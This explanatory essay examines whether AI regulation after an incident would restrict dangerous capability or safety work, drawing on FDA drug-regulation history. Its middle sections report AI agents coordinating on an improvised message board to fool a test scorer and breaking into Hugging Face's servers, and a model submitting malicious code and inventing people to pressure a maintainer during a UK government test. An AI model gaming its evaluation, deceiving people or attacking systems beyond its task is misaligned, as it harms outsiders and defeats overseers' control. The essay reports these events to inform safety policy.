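# Would AI regulation after an incident restrict dangerous capability, safety work, or neither?

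## What is post-incident AI regulation, and what could it restrict?

Post-incident regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means laws, government orders and enforcement actions that officials adopt or propose mainly because an AI system has done something harmful or alarming. Older technologies have been regulated this way too, as when a medicine injures people and a stricter law on medicines follows. The issue became pressing for AI in the summer of 2026, when several companies and a British government institute found that AI systems had attacked outside computers or people during tests, and bills, orders and lawsuits followed.

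AI regulation after an incident could restrict dangerous capability, safety work, or neither. Dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons. Rules can restrict the ability itself, the training that produces it, or the deployment that spreads it. A limit on training the strongest models would restrict dangerous capability if developers complied. Safety work is research and testing intended to find or reduce the risks of AI. A ban on asking a model to attack anything would restrict this work, because testers do this routinely. A rule covering only products on sale would restrict neither if the danger is in a model that its developer never released.

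One law can restrict both dangerous capability and safety work, and legislators' intentions do little to determine its effects. A legislator may want to stop AI systems from hacking and still write a rule that burdens safety work more than the danger that prompted it (a "misdirected rule"). Rules written after disasters in other fields have had mixed success in avoiding this.

### What safety work needs

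Open research, interpretability and safety testing are the parts of safety work that a hasty rule could most easily restrict, and each depends on something different.

Open research depends on published models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it, look for flaws and repeat someone else's experiment on the same system. Academics and small groups mostly cannot train a strong model themselves, so restricting the publication of weights would come close to restricting their research. But anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the file back. Defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was attacked in July 2026, its staff were already using open-source models to contain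 the intrusion by the time OpenAI contacted them (OpenAI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* adds that the help came from a Chinese open-weight model, which a nervous legislature might well want to restrict.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers record what happens inside the network while it processes text, then strengthen or suppress part of that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can't do this through a chat window. They need the model's weights, which the developer must either publish or let them access. Even a developer's own precautions can obstruct this work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part, and restricted it from research access. This was understandable for a model that had just broken into another company, but it also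 kept the most informative model from researchers who might explain what went wrong.

Safety testing examines what a model can do and what it tends to do when nobody stops it. Much of it is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its flaws. Testers therefore need permission to cause bad behaviour, usually with some safety filters switched off. They also need access to the model itself, preferably before public release. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, has no legal power to make a company hand one over. It relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

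Private testers are in the same position. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI set the dates the investigators could look at and could redact non-public information. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they say some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction were affected by knowing that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. A company that admits testers voluntarily can stop if doing so becomes legally risky. A rule could therefore reduce outside testing without banning it, and some extra liability for the host might be enough.

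### Why the line is hard to draw

The same experiment is often both dangerous and protective. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a tester has to let it try, and a model that succeeds has used the dangerous capability being measured. Testers keep this harmless by using an isolated computer (a "sandbox"), a simulated network and invented targets. If this containment fails, the test becomes a real attack, even though its purpose has not changed.

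Testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides how good the model is at hacking, and a criminal who steals the model or gets around the filter would be using the model without it. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers the incident described below, gives this as the reason for testing under "deliberately permissive conditions". OpenAI also ran its own cyber tests without the usual filters, to estimate the most its models could do.

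OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This seems to be both a reason to keep these safeguards on during tests and evidence that tests run with them on could badly understate what the model would do without them. A flat rule requiring or forbidding the safeguards during tests would therefore have drawbacks.

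The same problem affects research into what went wrong. To find out why a model had attacked real people during AISI's test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) rebuilt the situation in simulation and let the model attack again. It frequently did so even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This showed that a model's reassuring answers are poor evidence of how it will behave, which the researchers could not have learned from interviews alone. A law against causing an AI system to carry out a cyberattack might prohibit this study, depending on how the drafters defined an attack, but a law against letting an AI system attack people who have not agreed to it would not.

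### The Hugging Face attack

The larger of the two incidents began in early July 2026 as a routine measurement, when OpenAI ran many AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, running commands and reacting to the results. METR puts the number of agents at tens of thousands, though its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee it was about 10,000 (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet.

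Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 exercises, and almost all the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from that group. On July 8, one stuck agent left a message in a shared part of OpenAI's systems, and others found it. By July 13, on METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. After the first day or so, most of these were about how to cheat. Around 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

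The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were worried about a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, its staff linked it to the break-in the next day, and the company went public on July 21. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and OpenAI concluded that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the episode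 a "warning shot" and paused one stage of training for the models it was preparing to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold.

METR's counts are the best available, but they cover only July 7 to 13. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until July 19, outside the period the investigators could examine.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

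The second incident followed within days of OpenAI's announcement, this time during testing by a government. Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

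In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, publicly used software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it conceded that human vigilance had narrowly prevented harm in several cases. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28 and published its account a week later.

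The agents did not escape containment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Nobody told the agents to deceive people or to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent cases. The incident shows that a model can behave this way without being told to, but it gives little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use, and AISI does not offer a rate.

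### What a rule could hit

Both incidents happened during safety tests, as did most of the others that became public that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by its Claude models, all during hacking exercises that an outside firm had mistakenly connected to the internet. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists similar disclosures by Meta and Google. A legislator who looks for what these events have in common will find people running powerful models with the filters off and telling them to hack, and the obvious rule is to forbid that.

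The Hugging Face problem surfaced during the test but probably began earlier. The first message on an improvised board dates from May 12, during a training run. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the environment's limits had become more common during training, that training had then rewarded them, and that this may have shaped how the model behaved in July. If so, a ban on such tests would have left the model's habits unchanged and removed one of the chances to notice them.

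A rule could also fail to cover the models involved in an incident. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A week after the disclosure, the law professor Klonick (2026) observed in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to models that a laboratory uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about Europe's reporting rules.

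Some burdens on testing may still be justified. AISI's exercise put strangers at risk without their consent, and the institute has accepted that its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Klonick, who thinks the companies were careless and the talk of rogue machines overdone, wants security standards for internal red-teaming and independent audits of how laboratories contain their models. Such requirements would slow testers down, but they address the failure of containment. They govern how people run dangerous tests, not whether they may run them, though even rules of this kind can in effect bar laboratories from testing if only the richest can afford to comply.

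Testing can also stop without any new law. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident while it added live monitoring and tighter network controls. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work only around October 1, two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Forkast reported that Anthropic paused all its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23.

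## Who expects which outcome, and why?

Most arguments about how governments would respond to an AI disaster predate the incidents of 2026. They appeared mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many people think advanced AI could kill everyone or take permanent control. The people who made these arguments often share this fear but disagree about whether governments would reduce the danger.

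These writers call an AI accident a "warning shot" if it is bad enough to alarm people but leaves them time to react. Safety researchers were using the term for the Hugging Face attack within a day of OpenAI's disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, calling it a clear one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the magazine that the attack should be a wake-up call because nobody had intended it and it caused real harm. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that the term is circular, since people count an event as a warning shot only if it has convinced them of the risk. Agreement that the attack was a warning shot is therefore little evidence of what legislators will do next.

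### The rules will miss the danger

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023) contains four short stories about laws that go wrong. Its pseudonymous author, 1a3orn, presents them as patterns rather than forecasts, but expects more than one to appear if heavy regulation passes.

In the first story, a company's safety researcher is worried about some capabilities of a new model that she hasn't fully explored. Her manager tells her to drop the matter. The regulator won't approve the model until she fixes a slight loss of accuracy in recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, and Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the thing that worries her. The safety team has to work on legal requirements first, even though nobody in the story is against safety. 1a3orn compares this to the ethics committees that review research on human subjects, and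 adds that lawmakers will probably pick the wrong theory of AI safety, because there are nearly as many theories as theorists.

The second story is about an agency that rations computing power. Large developers and defence contractors get permission through a mostly pre-filled web form, while the agency repeatedly refuses, without explanation, to let a small group run a harmless interpretability experiment. The coalition that created the agency wanted incompatible things, so the agency follows procedures that suit its usual applicants instead of pursuing a goal.

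The third story is the closest to post-incident regulation, because fear prompts the law. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its leading AI companies and bans linking more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers emigrate, and other countries keep developing AI. Within one to four years AI is as capable as before, but the work now happens in places where people care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on weak systems in the meantime turns out to be useless.

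In the last story, Congress requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. This makes every useful open model illegal. Customers have to buy from a few very large companies, whose profits double, and independent interpretability researchers lose the weights they were studying.

The stories are useful because they describe failures that need different fixes. A research exemption might help the small group that wanted computing power, but it would do nothing for the company researcher, who has permission to do safety work but lacks the time. However, the stories are fiction, and 1a3orn's real evidence is a couple of one-line comparisons with other fields. This is enough to show how a rule could go wrong, but it gives very little indication of how often that would happen.

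Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, expects governments to restrict civilian AI while pushing ahead with the most dangerous uses themselves, as they did with nuclear technology. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who cannot vote in the next election, so he expects governments to neglect it as they have neglected public debt and climate change. In his view, they have much stronger reasons to race for military AI and to protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. He argues that omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, would make the rules even more harmful.

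Tabarrok argues that even a very successful campaign to change these incentives can produce the opposite of what campaigners wanted. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and so obstructs the shift away from fossil fuels. He sees signs of the same thing in a 2023 Senate hearing, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

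A reader commenting on Tabarrok's essay found it odd to distrust governments for thinking only about the next election, but rely on companies that think only about the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that a company's value today reflects its expected future earnings, so its owners have a reason to protect those earnings, just as a retiring farmer has a reason not to ruin soil he is about to sell. This argument works for harms that would reduce the company's value, but it seems much weaker for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who own no shares in it.

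Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, complained that the essay ignored what supporters of regulation actually believe. He said they know regulation often misfires but want to try it because they think the world is in even more danger without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that supporters had thought hard about how rules captured by industry might increase the risk, since he had seen almost nothing written on it. He also rejected the form of the argument. Borrowing from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he said that if your view implies everything is probably lost, your best hope is that the view is wrong, and in that case you should avoid drastic measures that could make things worse. Ngo thought rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing a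 catastrophe themselves, through totalitarianism or because governments would handle the technical problem worse than companies.

Ngo and Kokotajlo may disagree less than they seem to. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. He doesn't want more AI regulation in general, and Ngo objects to much stronger measures than this.

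Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause in training stronger models, a blunter measure than most proposed laws, would hinder safety research. She says researchers make complex systems safe through trial and error, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. As evidence, she points to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on. She thinks the theories they produced did very little good and perhaps some harm.

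Belrose also expects that some countries would refuse to join any realistic pause, and that the least careful researchers would move there or work for them remotely. Chips would keep improving during the pause. She assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years, and developers could use all of it on the day the pause ended. Safety researchers would need official approval during the pause because their work might also make models more capable. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists a related objection that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they would fall behind the others.

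The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no strong models, whereas a pause would leave them every model that already exists. In 2023 the best of these was GPT-4, and Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. A pause today would leave researchers with models that have attacked strangers' computers without being told to, for reasons that are still far from understood. Belrose's worry about official approval doesn't depend on the comparison and seems harder to dismiss.

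In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Anton Leicht describes a version of the worry that doesn't depend on a badly drafted law. He expects each incident to give the intelligence agencies more control over American AI policy. Officials would respond to real dangers one at a time, and companies would end up having to ask before releasing a model, hosting one or sending weights abroad. Once the agencies classified the relevant information, outsiders couldn't check their work. Leicht notes that people worried about AI safety were glad to see METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and thinks many would feel much worse about an overconfident intelligence agency doing it. But he accepts that the security risks are real, and he wants Congress to pass a law soon, partly to limit what officials can do without one.

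Critics can also make almost any bill look misdirected by assuming the worst about whoever will enforce it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *AI #179 Part 2* about a bill from the summer of 2026. The first analysis he saw conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI, then condemned it because the regulator could change the thresholds. That objection applies to any law that lets officials update a number, including laws that need updating to avoid the outdated rules in 1a3orn's first story. A reader of *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, an essay with a similar argument to 1a3orn's, argues instead that weak or compromised governments might well achieve nothing, but that this doesn't mean they would make AI less safe.

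### A disaster will curb AI development

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island is a better comparison for an AI disaster than COVID-19, which others had taken as evidence that governments ignore even enormous disasters. The meltdown did not conclusively kill anyone, but it led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. The author thinks the responses differed because people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas they can blame a reactor's owner and the nuclear industry. An AI model also has an owner and an industry behind it, so the author expects a near shutdown of AI research if journalists could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths.

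The author expects a large response if AI causes a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, but thinks AI is unlikely to cause one without going on to kill everyone. The author also doesn't expect the response to be sensible, based on the American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which included a war in the wrong country and a vast expansion of the security agencies.

Several commenters accepted the point about blame but still doubted the conclusion. One expected a large disaster to produce strong rules, but thought smaller disasters caused by weaker systems were more likely and would not produce them. The same commenter noted that the United States can prevent meltdowns by banning reactors at home, whatever other countries do, but that preparing for pandemics is more complicated. AI seems closer to pandemics in this respect, since a system built abroad could still do harm. Another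 commenter imagined that a nuclear warhead explodes in a city and people disagree over whether an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident was responsible. A year later, there would be a fairly convincing case that it was an AI, but some experts would still disagree and the disaster would no longer be news.

In the comment most relevant to safety work, a reader expected Congress to ban or require things by criteria that make sense to Congress. The reader saw a substantial chance that Congress would make "several winning strategies actually illegal by accident" and steer researchers towards the most dangerous directions. The post treats AI research as a single thing that a disaster would stop. If the post is right about the scale of the backlash, safety researchers might have to stop along with everyone else.

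A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, makes nearly the same prediction but considers the outcome harmful. It warns that one large incident could set back AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, delaying new medicines and letting China overtake the United States. It recommends that the government keep its technical experts and set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, so that it can write narrow rules early and avoid sweeping ones later. This argument gives people who want fast progress a reason to support safety testing.

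The Hugging Face attack only partly tests these predictions. The company responsible had confessed, so attribution was not a problem. But nobody died, and the damage was far less than anything that either the LessWrong post or the Just Security article described.

### Little will change

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told fellow campaigners in early 2021 to treat COVID-19 as a practice run. His test case was research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. It looked like an easy target because few scientists do it, governments often pay for it, and a virus had just killed tens of millions of people and cost the world trillions of dollars. In Soares's judgement, the campaigners achieved approximately nothing. He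 expects a government that failed on virus research to fail on AI too, because AI has vast commercial interests behind it and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

Readers offered counterexamples, including Y2K preparations, asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. In some of these cases governments acted before anything had gone wrong. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of them, so matching past successes would not be enough. Another reader passed on the objection that governments can be competent at one thing and hopeless at an easier one, so a single failure isn't strong evidence. One British commenter had found it easy to influence policy during the same pandemic. Soares has some sympathy for the idea that his side's advisers were too junior in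 2021 and would carry more weight in twenty years, though he doubts that sane advisers make much difference.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, gives a further reason for pessimism. It argues that an AI that could really defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and the response will probably address that system. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease, for example, AI companies could say that bad people were the real danger all along, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. A disaster could therefore speed up AI development rather than halt it.

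The two authors accept that politicians could use even a minor AI accident to ban superhuman AI, if enough of them were ready beforehand. They compare this to the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. The example also gives reason to doubt the two authors' hopes, since people with quite different plans can be ready too.

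Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on this preparation. In *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone*, she sets three conditions for an event to change minds. People must already know that such an event would be evidence of danger, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to an obvious next step.

Elmore imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and decides that the deaths of several thousand intensive-care patients would minimize costs and suffering. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and give different causes, including a power cut and a faulty software update. One family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people start to debate end-of-life care. Elmore concludes that what campaigners gain from a disaster will depend on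 the work they did beforehand. She runs a campaign, so she has an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. In the comments, readers connected her argument to the idea in political science that a shock briefly opens a window for new policy, and one suggested keeping finished proposals ready for that moment. *Preparing for a warning shot* complains that almost nobody is working on what to do when one comes.

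Others think governments may act without a catastrophe. Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that pessimists are comparing AI with the wrong things. In his view, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating because their own lives weren't at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understand this, he expects them to treat it like the threat of war. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. One reader doubted that beliefs change this way, arguing that most people need to feel something before they revise a belief. Krueger's theory also requires politicians to accept that AI could cause human extinction, which many experts do not accept.

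Whether it is acceptable to wait for an incident before regulating may depend on the danger. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), also from Astral Codex Ten, argues that campaigners should use their limited political influence to push for early action only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. It gives the example of a takeover by a superhuman AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. It excludes criminals hacking people with open-weight models, which is an argument against restricting open research in advance.

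A law that restricts very little could still be useful. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* says that modest rules would hardly reduce the risk of extinction directly. But if companies must publish their safety tests and may not punish whistleblowers, alarming behaviour is more likely to become public, and governments can start finding out who is able to build dangerous systems, which they will need to know later. The weakness in this case, which the essay acknowledges, is that modest rules might let politicians say that they have dealt with the problem, instead of leading to stronger rules. The essay reports mixed results from research on how small commitments lead to larger ones.

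### Comparing two slowdowns

Whether a rule helps depends on how much it slows dangerous capability compared with safety work, not on strictness alone, though much of this argument is about how strict the rules would be.

Suppose that, at today's pace, developers will build a dangerous model in five years, but researchers need six years to learn how to control it. With no new rule, the model arrives a year before researchers can control it. The invented figures below show how four rules would change that gap.

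| Rule | Speed of capability work | Speed of safety work | Model arrives after | Safety work done by then (6 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that changes nothing | 100% | 100% | 5 years | 5 years' worth |
| A limit on training, with research exempt | 50% | 80% | 10 years | 8 years' worth |
| A ban on tests that involve hacking | 100% | 60% | 5 years | 3 years' worth |
| A freeze on both kinds of work | 50% | 50% | 10 years | 5 years' worth |

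The freeze, the strictest rule in the table, delays the model by five years. That delay might be valuable for other reasons, but the model still arrives with a year of safety work undone, as it would with no rule. The ban on hacking tests looks tough but makes things worse. Only the limit on training lets the researchers finish the safety work before the model arrives, even though it slows them down.

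Belrose would dispute the 80% because she thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. If she is right, a limit on training would slow safety work nearly as much as a freeze would. Soares would expect most real laws to belong in the first row.

The table also assumes that developers will use whatever the researchers find. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that without regulation, developers can ignore those findings. Careful companies would adopt the new precautions and slow down while reckless ones would not, so the leading company would be more likely to be reckless. If so, a law that made every developer take known precautions could reduce the danger even if it slowed safety research slightly.

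### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to avoid extinction. Much of it is about facts, and the record of other technologies has some bearing on most of these:

- Tabarrok's case is stronger if officials fear visible harm so much that they block things that would have prevented more harm. Drug approval is a good place to look, because researchers can sometimes count the people on both sides.
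- The LessWrong post on curtailed research predicts a large response whenever there is a company to blame. Elmore thinks the response depends on what campaigners did beforehand, and Soares thinks that even a huge disaster may change little.
- It is unclear whether the content of a rule comes from the incident itself or from proposals that somebody had ready. If it comes from ready proposals, it matters a great deal who wrote them and what they wanted.
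- Belrose thinks safety researchers need ever stronger models. If they can learn most of what they need from existing ones, a limit on training would cost them much less.
- 1a3orn and Belrose expect dangerous work to move abroad or to slip through loopholes, and Tabarrok expects armed forces to continue it. A rule that only careful companies obey could slow safety work more than capability.
- 1a3orn expects a bad rule to stay in place because nobody can change the procedures. If legislators and regulators usually correct their mistakes within a few years, a hasty law is much less of a risk, though a few years is a long time in AI.

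## Do drug regulators weigh visible harms above lost benefits?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. The agency can err by approving a drug that harms people (a false approval) or by rejecting one that would have helped them (a false rejection). Delay is a milder kind of false rejection, since patients go without a good drug until the agency approves it.

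When a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, the victims can be identified, their families can testify, and journalists can find out who signed the approval. When a good drug arrives three years late, some patients die who would have lived, but usually nobody can tell which ones, because others would have died even with the drug. These "statistical" victims appear only as a difference between two death rates. Seidman (1977) argues in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that members of Congress care more about the victims they can see. He compares this to mining, where people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer.

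The mining example also shows that this bias can make rules too weak. An AI disaster that has not happened yet has only statistical victims, so a biased legislature would do too little to prevent it. After an incident, the danger has visible victims, but the accidents that safety work prevents are still invisible. If officials in general weigh harms this way, rules written after an incident could easily sacrifice safety work.

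### A weight on visible harm

Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of being good. If it is good it saves *B* lives, and if it is bad it kills *H* people. A regulator who counts all deaths equally approves the drug when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

A regulator who minds visible deaths more multiplies the harm by a weight, *w*, that is greater than 1:

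*p* × *B* > *w* × (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of being good. If it is good, it saves 1,000 people. If it is bad, it kills 1,500 before doctors notice and the company withdraws it. The expected benefit is 800 lives and the expected harm is 300, so approval saves 500 lives on average. But if *w* is 3, the 300 expected deaths count as 900, and the regulator rejects the drug, as it would for any *w* above about 2.7. To approve the drug, a regulator using equal weights needs to be 60% sure that it is good, compared with 82% when *w* is 3.

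The regulator might instead ask for another trial. If the figures above describe one year of sales and the trial takes a year, waiting also loses 500 lives on average, even if the trial then settles the question.

A weight above 1 can be reasonable. A scandal can make people distrust medicines that work, and many people think it is worse to kill a patient who was in no danger than to fail to save one who was. The weight is also hard to infer from a decision, because a regulator who counts all deaths equally would also reject this drug if they gave it only a 55% chance of being good. So evidence that an agency delayed good drugs doesn't by itself show that it gave visible harm too much weight.

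### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Under a 1938 law, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within sixty days, a period the agency could extend.

Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in many countries from the late 1950s. Thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with missing or malformed limbs. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the tests were inadequate and held up the application. President Kennedy gave her a medal for that decision.

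Americans took the drug anyway, because the 1938 law put almost no limits on experiments. According to Seidman, doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

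Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. The hearings behind them had started over concern about the price and advertising of drugs that might not work, according to Danzon and Keuffel (2014) in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*. Some of the new law addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Companies now had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving a drug to people, and had to obtain patients' consent. The law also ended automatic approval. But its most demanding addition was that companies had to prove, normally through controlled trials, that a drug worked. Thalidomide would probably have passed that test, since it was an effective sedative.

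Drug applications became much longer. Seidman cites the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA's average review time rose from seven months before the law to 27 months by 1967.

There was a good case for requiring proof that drugs work. Patients couldn't judge a drug for themselves, and a doctor who saw a few dozen cases learned little about whether it worked, so both depended on the manufacturer for information. Where regulation was looser, as in Latin America, manufacturers claimed more for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards. An ineffective drug can also kill a patient who takes it instead of one that works.

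### The missing drugs

Fewer new drugs reached Americans after 1962. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. No one seriously disputes the decline, but people disagree about its cause and about whether the missing drugs were any good.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to answer this in 1973. He estimated how the number of new drugs responded to growth in the demand for medicines from 1948 to 1962, then used this to project how many there would have been without the 1962 amendments to US drug law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) gives his projection as about 41 new drugs a year, compared with the actual 16. The number of new US drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain's.

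Peltzman then asked whether the law had merely removed useless drugs. He reasoned that if doctors had been buying drugs on false promises, demand would fall as they found out. He found little difference between demand for new drugs shortly after launch and demand four years later, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that avoiding ineffective drugs saved roughly $100 million a year, but that having fewer drugs and less information about them lost $300 million to $400 million a year, and weaker competition another $50 million. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

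An obvious weakness of his estimate of the decline is that it attributes the whole gap between the projected and actual number of drugs to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that any other change after 1962 that affected the number of new drugs would also contribute to that gap. For example, chemists might have already found the drugs that were easy to discover, or safety testing might have become more expensive as the science improved.

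At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA also objected that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's definition of "important" was highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. According to Grabowski and colleagues, most lists by academics also showed a fall in important drugs.

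Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, attacked the idea that sales measure a drug's value. He mentioned a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. His objection was good, because if doctors can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works, demand for a useless drug could stay steady for years. But Peltzman had some support from expert ratings. Grabowski and colleagues report that by these ratings fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

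Nelson also repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman said he was an economist and that his argument didn't need a list, since many of the missing drugs were ones that nobody had developed. Nelson told him that in that case his study was "totally useless". The exchange is a clear example of the problem that statistical victims have in politics.

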